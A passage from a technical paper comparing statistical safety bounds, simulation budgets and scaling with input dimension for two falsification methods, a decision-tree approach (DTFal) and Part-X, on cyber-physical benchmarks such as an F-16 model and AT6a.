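Bounding the failure rate of every safe leaf separately takes many runs. For 16 leaves, if all the bounds must hold together with 95% confidence, the tester can allow each one an error probability of $0.05/16$. Each leaf then needs 574 passing runs for a bound of 1%, or 9,184 in total. If the tester only needs to bound the failure rate over the combined safe area, 299 passing runs sampled uniformly from that area are enough. However, most inputs in a small leaf could still fail without violating the combined bound.

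Part-X places its cuts at midpoints along random inputs, so their positions do not depend on the outcomes. But it uses the same runs to decide when to stop cutting a box and to judge whether the box is safe. Its analysis instead uses a bound from learning theory, which limits the share of wrongly classified inputs in a box, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, to

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P} + \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\ln n + 1}{n}$$

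where $P$ is a probability attached to the box. In the most favourable case, $P = 1$, and with $\alpha = 0.05$, 40 runs give a bound of 28%, compared with 7% from the simple formula. A bound of 1% takes about 1,910 runs instead of 299. The bound for the whole partition is weaker still, because it multiplies a factor of one minus this quantity for every box. With ten boxes of 40 runs each, the guaranteed probability is at most about 3.5%. It is also unclear whether the bound applies to runs that Bayesian optimisation has chosen, since bounds of this kind normally assume independent random samples.

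### Runs, computing time and the number of inputs

DTFal took 1.3 seconds per simulation on the F-16. At that rate, 299 fresh runs would take about six and a half minutes, and Part-X's budget of 2,000 would take about 43 minutes. At one hour per simulation, they would take 12 days and 83 days. The 299 runs are in addition to those used to build the tree, but the calculation afterwards is trivial. Part-X also needs time for its models. Khandait and colleagues report that simulation accounted for only 39% of its running time on the F16 benchmark and 53% on AT6a. Fitting DTFal's tree took a fraction of a second.

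The bound from fresh runs is the same for three inputs as for 40, because it depends only on how many runs pass. Gaussian processes are much more sensitive to the number of inputs. Part-X assumes that the correlation between two points falls with distance as

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j \theta_j (x_j - x'_j)^2\Big)$$

where $\theta_j$ says how quickly the robustness value changes along input $j$. With inputs between 0 and 1, two random points differ by $1/6$ per input in average squared distance. If every $\theta_j$ is 1, the correlation at the average distance is 0.61 for three inputs and 0.001 for 40. A run then tells the model almost nothing about a typical untried input. Small values of $\theta_j$ for unimportant inputs would help, but 20 to 40 runs are too few to estimate 40 such values reliably.

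Branching has a similar limit. Each undecided box needs at least 20 new runs per round, so if every box stays undecided, a budget of 2,000 runs allows about five rounds of halving. Five cuts are useful for the F-16's three inputs, but AT6a depends on at least 12 numbers, and cutting each of them once would produce 4,096 boxes and require more than 80,000 runs. Part-X also chooses at random which input to cut. If only two of the 12 numbers matter, five successive cuts will include fewer than one useful cut on average.

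When a system has many inputs but only a few matter, fitting a tree and testing its safe leaves with fresh runs seems more practical than Part-X, because the tree can make all its splits on those few inputs. With three or four inputs and a smooth robustness value, Part-X can estimate violating fractions of the input space that are far too small to measure with a few thousand random runs. Pedrielli and colleagues left its use in higher dimensions to later work.
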